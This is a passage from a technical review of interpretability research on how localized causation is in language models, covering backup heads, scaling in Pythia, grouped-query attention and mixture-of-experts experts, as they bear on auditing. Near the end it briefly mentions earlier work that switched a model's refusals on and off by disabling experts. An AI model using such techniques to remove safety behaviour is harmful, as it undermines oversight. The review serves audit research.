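Those other heads may matter too. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups instead. Adding the top eight to an incomplete description of the circuit also made the description more accurate. The gap between how the described circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers shrank from 0.47 to 0.24 logits, compared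 with 0.30 for the original published circuit, which includes the backups.

The evidence outside this circuit is much weaker. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with direct measurements of repair in 12 other test cases, all involving the indirect-object task or the copying of repeated sequences. The two agreed in direction in 11 cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that CoAx selected completed a circuit for repeated sequences better than random heads did. They outperformed the model's next most obvious heads for the same job, a tougher comparison, in only five of the eight.

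CoAx also targets only one of the two kinds of repair. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows, but a counterweight's effect shrinks when the component it opposes is removed. Head 10.7 should therefore rank near the bottom, even though it accounts for much of the repair in this task. An auditor could check the bottom of the list too, but would also find heads there that acted through the name movers and lost their influence when those were removed. Direct effects in the intact model can separate the two, because a counterweight writes directly against the answer.

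## Comparisons across model sizes

Most of the evidence on backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. To learn whether causation changes as models grow, researchers need a series of models that differ in size and little else. The most useful public series is Pythia, which has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Each standard model saw about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 334 billion, so none completed a full pass, and the published settings give a dropout rate of zero. These models therefore meet both conditions that, on the first guess, should localize causation.

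### Where a lost contribution goes

Gupta and colleagues measured how much of a lost contribution the rest of the network compensates for in six Pythia models of different sizes, the smallest with 410 million parameters. They used the indirect-object task, on which every model ranks the right name above the wrong one for at least 99% of prompts, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05 logits.

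They first identified each model's retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its score, much like the name movers in GPT-2 small. They then set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero and accounted for the result with the equation

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

- *D*, the deficit, is what the removed heads had been writing directly towards the margin.
- *R*, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads push against the right name after the removal.
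- *B*, the backup response, is the net change in what all the other heads and feed-forward blocks write, including any retrieval heads that are still on.
- *N* is the effect of the final rescaling of the residual stream.
- *H*, the harm, is how far the margin actually falls.

Gupta and colleagues define *N* as whatever the other terms leave over, so the equation always balances. It is useful for identifying which kind of repair changes with model size. In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the backup response, 0.32 from release and the rest from rescaling.

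Release and backup also respond to different things. In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads but let every other component receive it. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads therefore seem to react to wider changes in the computation rather than simply to a missing input.

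### The same damage in six models

Removing ten heads takes away between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at equal deficits. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the rest of the 410-million-parameter model supplied about 0.55 logits, which left the margin slightly larger than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same deficit reduced the margin by about 0.38 logits.

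They then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts, with deficits of about 0.8 logits:

| Model | Deficit (*D*) | Release (*R*) | Backup (*B*) | Rescaling (*N*) | Harm (*H*) | Harm as a share of the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
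| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

Larger models clearly repair less of the damage, but the change looks abrupt rather than gradual. The three smaller models repair all of it and the three larger ones repair between a third and a half, with nearly all of the drop coming between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Because there is only one trained model at each size, nobody can tell whether the drop would occur at the same point if the suite were retrained. The study's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

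The small models also repair the damage in different ways. The 410M model relies mostly on release, while the 1B and 1.4B models rely almost entirely on backup. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models favour the right name too strongly, so later heads have to push it back down. In the 410M model, the copy-suppression heads normally take about 1.1 logits off the margin, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so there is much more suppression to release.

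The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Gupta and colleagues measured the margin after each layer, it rose above its final value in the four smaller models but not in the two larger ones. Suppression and overshoot also tended to grow and shrink together during training. But the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

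They also tested how much the responses matter by holding some of the responding heads at their original outputs. In the 1B model this raised the harm by only 0.10 logits, even though the heads outside the removed and copy-suppression groups had added 1.1 logits. When they held the copy-suppression heads as well, the harm rose to 0.82 logits, about the size of the deficit. The two kinds of repair evidently compensate for each other. The copy-suppression heads suppress the right name as much as before while the backup keeps its score high. If the backup fails, the score drops, and these heads offset the loss by suppressing the name less.

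In the 12B model, preventing the backup raised the harm by 0.30 logits, although the heads' net response was only 0.07. Large models therefore still have protective backups. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses of many heads may partly cancel each other out, but they have not tested this.

The Pythia models also differ in how much training they received relative to their size. Each was trained on the same number of tokens, so the 410M model had about 730 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25. Small models may repair more because they are small or because they trained for so long relative to their size. This makes it harder to extrapolate to frontier models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose ratio of training tokens to parameters is close to those of the smaller Pythia models if we count only active parameters, but close to those of the larger ones if we count all parameters.

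### More heads, but about the same share

While repair falls with size, the number of heads involved rises. Gupta and colleagues counted the retrieval heads in each model, and also the responding heads, meaning the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the positive response to the damage. Dividing their counts by the total number of heads, which follows from the layers and heads per layer that Biderman and colleagues list, gives a different picture:

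| Model | Heads in total | Retrieval heads | Responding heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 98 (26%) | 9 (2.3%) |
| 1B | 128 | 27 (21%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| 1.4B | 384 | 105 (27%) | 14 (3.6%) |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 (28%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 (26%) | 32 (3.1%) |
| 12B | 1,440 | 389 (27%) | 34 (2.4%) |

The number of retrieval heads grows fourfold from the smallest of these models to the largest, from 98 to 389, but so does the total number of heads, so the share barely changes. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of heads and almost the same number of retrieval heads, although the 1.4B model has more than three times as many parameters. The 1B model has few retrieval heads, but its designers also gave it fewer, larger heads overall. The number of retrieval heads therefore seems to depend mostly on how many heads the designers included, and little on model size itself.

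Both figures matter to an auditor. The share, which describes how work is organized within the model, stays roughly constant here, but the number of components the auditor has to find and test keeps growing.

The count of retrieval heads also overstates how diffuse causation is, because it includes heads based on where they attend, regardless of how much they contribute. A head can get half of its score just for attending from the second mention of the wrong name to the first, and it needs an average score of only 0.1 to count. The ten strongest retrieval heads added at least 1.3 logits in every model, about a quarter of the margin or more. Even in the 12B model, a few heads contribute a good deal to the margin, while several hundred others contribute little or nothing.

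### Rounding the heads to four bits

Gupta and colleagues repeated the accounting, using quantization to cause the damage. They rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits, choosing how many heads to round in each model to bring the deficit as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the 410M Pythia model to 0.91 in the 12B model, with some variation in between. In OPT, an older series of models from Meta, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

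So quantization that looks harmless in a small model may do more damage in a large one, even if it harms the heads equally in both. A small model's outputs are also a poor guide to what rounding has done inside it. In a separate test on the 410M model with deliberately crude rounding, ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

The experiment does not closely match real deployment. Gupta and colleagues rounded only the retrieval heads and left everything else in full precision, including the copy-suppression heads. A developer who quantizes a whole model also damages the components that would otherwise make repairs. Two of the Pythia models, 1.4B and 2.8B, never reached the target deficit, even with 40 and 170 heads rounded, respectively.

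They also pruned each model by switching off half of its heads. When that half included many of the ten strongest retrieval heads, the repair shrank as the models grew but stayed positive. With a more typical random half switched off, the repair stayed near zero with no clear trend, perhaps because these random halves also contained many of the heads that would have helped.

Comparing OPT with Pythia is relevant to dropout because *OPT* (2022) reports a dropout rate of 0.1 everywhere except the embeddings. Repair of quantization damage falls with model size in both families, so the decline doesn't depend on training without dropout. If dropout built lasting backups, one would expect OPT-6.7B to repair more of the damage, but it let 98% through.

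The two families differ in data, architecture and training recipe, and any of these could hide an effect of dropout. OPT-6.7B did show substantial repair when Gupta and colleagues removed heads outright. The Pythia models that Liu and colleagues trained with and without dropout would allow a much better test of dropout's effect. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second copy of their suite for about one and a half passes over a deduplicated corpus, which could give a first indication of whether repetition matters.

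### Shared keys and values

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention affects localization more than model size does. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens, and copies information from the value vectors of the tokens whose keys match. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Sharing saves memory because the model has to store the keys and values for all the preceding text.

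If a layer has *h* query heads and *k* sets of keys and values, each set serves *h*/*k* heads. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 sets per layer, so switching off one set disables 7 heads.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. One test measured induction, which means copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its induction ability. This took 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only 2 to 6 in the Qwen models.

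These numbers count different things, because one removal in Qwen silences six or seven query heads. The table compares the removals with the number of units that each model has available to remove:

| Model | Query heads silenced by one removal | Removals needed | Units available | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 22 | 384 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 28 | 1,024 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 2 | 48 | 4.2% |
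| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 | 56 | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 6 | 112 | 5.4% |

Measured by the number of query heads silenced, the Qwen models are no more localized than the Pythia models. The six removals in Qwen2.5-7B silence up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 silenced in Pythia-6.9B. The Qwen figures are upper limits because two removals could fall within the same group, in which case the second would silence no additional heads. Even so, most of the apparent difference in localization probably comes from the larger unit removed in Qwen.

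Grouped-query attention still gives an auditor the practical advantage of having fewer components to switch off. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 query heads but only 112 sets of keys and values, so testing every pair of sets takes about 6,200 ablations, compared with 307,000 for every pair of heads. However, each test is less specific because the heads that share a set may do different jobs.

### A circuit or a bottleneck

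On the indirect-object task, removing a single head did more than 80% damage in all three Qwen models, while the same damage in the Pythia models required removing two to five. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the decisive heads were in the first layer. Venkatesh reads this as a circuit that has collapsed into a single head, but the models may need these first-layer heads for every task.

Venkatesh's own results support this. In the 1.5B model, the same first-layer head ranked highest for the indirect-object task and for recalling facts such as the capital of France. In the 7B model, the top heads for the two tasks were neighbours that share their keys and values. The two tasks have little in common except that the model has to read the prompt. Venkatesh checked that removing a random middle-layer head was harmless, but removing the first-layer head and testing the model on unrelated text would have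 been a better control.

Other studies show how such bottlenecks arise. *Marginals Before Conditionals* studied a small four-layer transformer and found that every head in the first layer became critical once the model had learned its task. It attributed this to the heads' role in reading the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks it examined. One was an attention sink, a head that mostly attends to a fixed position regardless of the content.

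A different method found different heads in almost the same model. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) examined the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on five pairs of sentences in which the names swap roles. It copied the output of single heads and feed-forward blocks from one sentence of each pair into the other to see which carried the right name across. One head in layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, and one in layer 19 appeared in four. Copying between matched sentences picks out the components that carry the difference between them, whereas setting a head to zero also picks out anything the model needs to process text at all. The heads in layers 19 and 25 are therefore much better candidates than those found by zeroing for an auditor looking for the source of a particular behaviour.

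Several of Venkatesh's other figures are hard to interpret:

- The Pythia models barely preferred the right name to begin with. Their margins were 0.41 logits at 1.4B and 0.55 at 6.9B, compared with 4.21 and 3.95 on Gupta and colleagues' prompts, and a small margin is easier to destroy.
- The main text has Qwen2.5-0.5B needing eight removals to lose its factual recall, and presents the drop to one removal in the larger models as a sudden transition. But the table of results gives one removal for the 0.5B model too, and so does another sentence in the text. If the table is right, only the location of the critical head changes with size, from layer 4 to the first layer.
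- When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, the removals needed fell from 135 in the smallest model to 36 and then 4. On the 84 facts that all three models knew, they went from 135 to 50 and back up to 93.

In the last of these results, the trend between the two larger Pythia models reverses depending only on which facts are tested. The larger models recall more of the difficult facts but with less confidence, so less damage is needed to make their answers wrong. Low confidence therefore probably explains part of the apparent localization.

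Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and that only a matched pair of models could isolate the effect of attention. Some indirect support comes from multi-head latent attention, another design that shares keys and values, which compresses those of a layer into one small shared vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied this design and found the induction heads together in layer 12 instead of scattered over several layers. It proposes, only as a hypothesis, that the shared vector causes this. Since most deployed frontier models share keys and values in some way, a controlled experiment would be well worth running.

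### Counting connections instead of heads

A circuit can also gain or lose connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target.

Their search method goes through the connections between heads and feed-forward blocks one by one. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. The larger models kept a much smaller share of their connections, but they also had far more to begin with:

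| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept | Approximate number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share falls by a factor of eleven while the number of connections grows more than fivefold. Causation therefore looks more localized in larger models when measured by share, but more diffuse when measured by number. As with the heads, the 1B model stands out because it has so few components.

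The most informative comparison is between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same layout of layers and heads. The 1.4B model is twice as wide, and its circuits have about a third fewer connections. This is weak evidence that width localizes causation, because Makou and colleagues used a stricter threshold for the 410M model, and its circuits match the full model's predictions more closely. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, which is more than the difference between the two models.

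Even within one model, repeating the search can produce different circuits. Makou and colleagues ran it three times for each set of words, with fresh prompts each time. In the 70M model, about 79% of the connections found by either of two runs appeared in both, but in the 1.4B model only 38% did. The different circuits still worked about equally well. Two auditors running the same search on the larger model could therefore find mostly different circuits without either making a mistake.

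Even so, the copying task is not diffuse at the level of connections. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to almost zero in the other six. In the four larger models, the connections found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. There is therefore a stable core of connections, which an auditor can approximate by repeating the search and keeping those that recur.

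These results also cast doubt on Venkatesh's finding that Pythia-160M shows no measurable induction. Makou and colleagues found that the same model copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time. Their prompts repeat five words before the answer, whereas Venkatesh's repeat only one token, so the smaller model may need a longer cue.

### Features in larger Qwen models

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for diffuse causation at a finer level. It studied how Qwen3 models operate mem0, a program that gives an AI agent long-term memory. In the Write step, the model reads a conversation and extracts facts worth storing.

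They traced this step with transcoders, which are sparse networks that stand in for the feed-forward layers and break their activity down into features. They then switched off the features that recurred most often in the traced circuits and measured how far the probability of the model's own preferred output changed, beyond the change from switching off random features in the same layers:

| Features switched off | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
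|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.544 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.702 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.131 | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.297 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.287 | 0.351 | 0.383 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

In the 4B model, ten features have nearly the full effect. In the 8B model, the effect is still growing at 100 features, which fits Mao and colleagues' view that computation is spread over more features in larger models. The 14B model fits this view less well, because its effect levels off by 50 features and ten features have over 80% of it. In both larger models, 100 features have only about half as much effect as in the 4B model. This difference could be due to wider spread, to repair, or to attention heads, which the method does not trace.

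The models differed more sharply in a test of the whole memory system. Mao and colleagues switched off the features that accounted for 80% of the traced influence in the steps that write and read memories. The share of facts recalled fell from 90% to 24% in the 8B model but rose from 92% to 97% in the 14B model. Features that seem to carry most of a computation may therefore be unnecessary in a larger model from the same family. However, the 4B model also lost little recall, so the effect does not change steadily with model size.

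In the same study, Mao and colleagues tried to work out which step of the memory system had caused a wrong answer, as an auditor might need to. They switched off 30 features for each step and checked which set had the largest effect. They identified the right step in 57% of failures in the 4B model, 76% in the 8B model and 70% in the 14B model. They attribute the drop at 14B to computation being spread too widely for such small sets to capture, and suggest using larger sets.

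### An early look at 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that 32 of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 feed-forward blocks, together less than 1% of these components, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter.

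This result was encouraging, but it covers only the last step, in which components write to the output, and not the earlier computation that determines which answer is correct. Total effects were also only loosely related to direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head in layer 24 had a very large total effect because later heads depended on it. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour was distorting some of these measurements.

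The study can't show a trend with size, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is close to guessing. This problem will get worse as researchers study more advanced abilities, since a small model that lacks an ability has no circuit to compare.

### Why the measures disagree

Removing one head at a time can give similar results in two models even if one spreads an effect over more heads and compensates less for their removal. Suppose one head in a small model contributes 1.0 logit to an answer's margin, and the rest of the model makes up all of it when that head is removed. In a large model, ten heads contribute 0.1 each, and the rest of the model makes up 30% of any loss. Removing any one head doesn't change the margin in the small model and lowers it by only 0.07 in the large one, so an auditor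 who tests one head at a time finds almost no effect in either. Removing all the heads involved still has no effect in the small model but lowers the margin by 0.7 logits in the large one. If the Pythia results extend to larger models, removing whole groups of components will become more informative as models grow, but the groups will be harder to find.

How much a model compensates also depends on the type of damage. At a deficit of about 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up the whole deficit when Gupta and colleagues removed heads, but only 45% of it when they rounded them. A rounded head still produces output, and its errors may disturb other components in ways that a missing head doesn't. The dose argument of Ahmad and colleagues is another reason for caution, because setting heads to zero may disturb one model more than another. Gupta and colleagues matched the direct contribution that each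 model lost, but not the size of the change that later components received.

Repair also depends on how much of the model the experimenter removes. In the Hydra effect experiment, which removed whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested factual recall, later layers restored about 70% of the loss, compared with 32% in Pythia-6.9B. The experiments differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of models of that size.

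The same components can also look like the entire circuit when tested for sufficiency but like a minor part of it when tested for necessity. In one of the five sentence pairs in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, copying the outputs of six components from one sentence to the other restored the whole margin, but setting the same six to zero left 76% of the difference between the two sentences intact.

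How localized an ability appears can depend more on the unit studied than on model size. Venkatesh had to remove 28 attention heads to destroy 80% of the induction ability of Pythia-6.9B. But Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found that deleting a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream destroyed 82% to 96% of this ability in six models from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including Pythia-6.9B. The same ability can therefore be spread over many heads and still be localized to a small subspace, and there is no sign that this bottleneck disappears in larger models. The subspace serves copying in general, so an auditor who deleted it to stop one unwanted use of copying would also stop nearly all the others.

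## Studies of mixture-of-experts models

The models in the size comparisons are dense, meaning that every feed-forward neuron processes every token. Most frontier models now route each token to a few experts, which should localize causation at the level of experts. But these models also have far more components, and if an auditor removes an expert, the router can send its tokens to others.

### How routing works

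In a mixture-of-experts layer, each token goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's current vector by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. The router selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax converts the selected scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (Some models calculate the weights before the selection, so the selected ones add up to less.)
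4. Each selected expert computes an output, and the layer adds these outputs together, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The third column gives what each expert would add to the right answer's margin at full weight:

| | Router score | Margin at full weight | Router weight | Margin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
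| Expert 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Expert 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 4 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer adds 2.46 logits, all from experts 1 and 2. If the developer expanded the layer to 400 experts by adding 396 with lower scores, the same two would still be the only candidates for this token. In Kimi K3, each token uses about 1,500 of roughly 82,000 routed experts. Testing every pair of the experts in use would take about 1.1 million ablations, compared with 3.4 billion for every pair in the model.

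A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, but attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, which were routed to their own experts. A prompt of a few dozen tokens could therefore involve a large part of the model.

Ablation can also activate experts that the router had not selected. If an auditor sets expert 1's output to zero and leaves the routing weights unchanged, the margin falls from 2.46 to 0.27. If the auditor deletes expert 1 instead, the router selects expert 3 in its place, and the new weights of 0.62 and 0.38 give a margin of 1.38. The substitution recovers about half of the lost margin. This compensation is easier to anticipate than that of a dormant attention head, because the router's scores already show which expert ranks next.

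### Shared experts and load balancing

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore try to spread tokens about equally across the experts. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which describes the design behind DeepSeek's later models, adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but keeps it small because a larger one made the model worse. Later DeepSeek models also give each expert an adjustable bias that helps even out the load, according to the review *DeepSeek* (2025).

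Load balancing may make causation more diffuse. If the penalty pushes some tokens away from the expert that suits them best, other experts have to learn the same material. This would create redundancy even in a model trained without dropout, such as the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE. To reduce overlap between experts, DeepSeek adds shared experts, which process every token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that they are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to store it.

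Even with balancing, a model uses some experts much more than others for any one kind of text. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded the routing in a 35-billion-parameter model. The busier half of the experts in each layer received 89% of the routing weight on Wikipedia text and 81% on code, compared with the 50% they would receive if use were perfectly even. The paper still calls the load well balanced, since almost no expert went unused. The busiest experts also differed between the two kinds of text. The top 64 per layer overlapped by only 16%, compared with 25% by chance, and the difference in routing grew with depth.

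### Evidence that experts are specialized

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) present the broadest comparison of expert and dense models. They studied six expert models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral-8x7B, and six dense models, matched by active parameters where possible. To find how many neurons it takes to recognize a concept, they trained simple classifiers on the activity of between 1 and 64 neurons from a single expert or dense layer. They did this for 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "LaTeX superscript", and kept the best result for each from anywhere in the model.

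One neuron was often nearly as good as 64 in the expert models, but usually much worse in the dense models. The advantage was largest in models that use a small share of their experts per token, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128), and smaller in Mixtral (2 of 8). OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, also beat the dense OLMo-7B. These results agree with the toy experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues, in which expert networks had less superposition.

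Part of the advantage may come from the search for the best neuron, because OLMoE has about 1.05 million feed-forward neurons to choose from and OLMo-7B has about 350,000. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A neuron that recognizes a concept may not be necessary for any output.

They then examined whole experts. They gave a language model passages in which an expert had written strongly to the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert's job. Another model then used the description to tell new passages of this kind from ones where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. The jobs were narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

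To test causation, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 experts in OLMoE and wrote 20 sentences for each that should trigger the expert and promote a particular word. For example, "We need to address the elephant in the" should promote "room". They then ranked the experts in the layer by their direct effect on the word. In most cases the predicted expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so any selected expert that helps predict the word at all will usually be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the tested expert 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected for a random expert. It is more convincing that the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for it. Herbst and colleagues also measured only direct effects, so the test doesn't show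 whether the model would still predict the word without the expert.

The researchers lacked the resources to test the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but they expect similar results there. They don't claim that each expert has a single purpose, and they allow that some features may be spread across several experts.

### Steering very small experts

Researchers have intervened on experts in much smaller models. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction back, so it is effectively a single neuron with its own routing score.

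Because an expert writes only one direction, the words it promotes can be read from its weights. Ternovtsii and Bilak used this to find experts for particular kinds of word, and then intervened on them:

- Pushing the routing towards an expert for time words, such as "before" and "after", made such words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts. The median increase was 321%.
- Blocking that expert reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking an expert for place names reduced theirs by 23%.
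- Overwriting what the place-name expert writes cut the probability of place names by 46% and had no effect on unrelated prompts.

These experts are clearly causes of the outputs. But causation is only partly localized, since blocking them left about two thirds of the probability of time words intact. Also blocking up to 99 similar experts made no further difference, so the rest must come from somewhere else. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this control is easy to pass because the router rarely selects any given expert out of 1,024. Blocking random experts from among those the router selected would have been a better comparison.

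Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the words that each expert promotes. Even in this favourable design, only about 15% of the experts had a clear single purpose, and about 65% mixed several meanings. Steering was also much weaker for military and legal words, at about 20%, so content that would interest a safety auditor may be more widely spread. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that the results extend to larger models or larger experts.

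### Experts with several unrelated jobs

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that experts usually specialize in several unrelated things at once. Text contains many more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle more than one. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why these would be unrelated:

- Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they interfere little when they share an expert. This is the same argument that explains superposition in neurons.
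- A small training batch may cover only a few topics, but load balancing still requires the router to use every expert. It therefore has to split each topic among many experts.

The argument about batches is less convincing for large models. Lasy and colleagues themselves note that OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, which should cover many topics.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They then grouped all the experts' features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Twenty random features would fall into about 16.6. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. An expert's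 features are therefore more alike than a random set, but far from sharing a single subject.

Lasy and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Herbst and colleagues, who studied some of the same models. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups scored their descriptions of experts. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so a scorer that always answered "active" would get 0.67. They also took their positive passages from those where the expert's output was strongest. Lasy and colleagues drew passages more broadly, and only 15% were positive, so the same strategy would get 0.26. On their test, descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues' own method, which describes each expert feature by feature, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively. An expert can therefore appear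 to have a single purpose when it is most active but do many other things the rest of the time.

An expert can also receive varied inputs but do one thing with them. Herbst and colleagues measured how much the LaTeX bracket expert differs from the rest of its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert scored 0.07 for the tokens it receives and 0.35 for the tokens it promotes. The clusters in *RouterInterp* describe only what leads the router to select an expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups tokens that need similar processing.

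The main danger for an auditor is assuming that experts involved in a behaviour are dedicated to it. Lasy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers switched a model's refusals on and off by disabling a few experts. This shows that those experts are involved in refusing, but they may also have many other functions, and disabling them could change behaviour that the auditor never tested.

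### Removing half of the experts

Developers have reason to delete experts because a model has to keep all of them in memory, even though each token uses only a few. Their deletion experiments also show how much a model depends on its experts.

*DeepSeekMoE* reports an early test of how easily a model's experts can replace one another. For each token, the researchers disabled some of the experts with the highest scores and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more than in a model with the older GShard design, which had started with the same loss, so DeepSeek's experts were harder to replace. The shared expert was even harder to replace. When the researchers disabled it and used one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414.

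Later studies deleted experts permanently. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, scored each expert by the average size of its output, multiplied by its router weight, over the tokens that used it. They then removed the lowest-scoring half from each layer without retraining. The table compares this method with removing the half that the router selects least often:

| | Intact | Half removed, by output (REAP) | Half removed, by frequency |
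|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2** | | | |
| Writing code | 63.1% | 62.4% | 5.6% |
| Fixing software repositories | 55.4% | 57.6% | 0% |
| Using tools over several turns | 35.5% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0% | 64.3% | 43.9% |
| **Qwen3-Coder-480B** | | | |
| Writing code | 63.6% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Fixing software repositories | 54.0% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0% |
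| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 69.2% | 50.6% |

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and it still wrote code almost as well as before. They had used examples that included code to choose which experts to keep, and the pruned model was clearly worse than the original at multiple-choice questions. When they used general web text instead, the pruned models' coding ability collapsed, in some cases to zero. So coding may be localized to at most about half of the experts, and many of the others may be unrelated to it rather than backups for it.

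Removing experts in groups can also do more damage than their individual scores suggest. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, derived an upper limit on the error that a removal causes. For a token that would have used two deleted experts, the limit is proportional to

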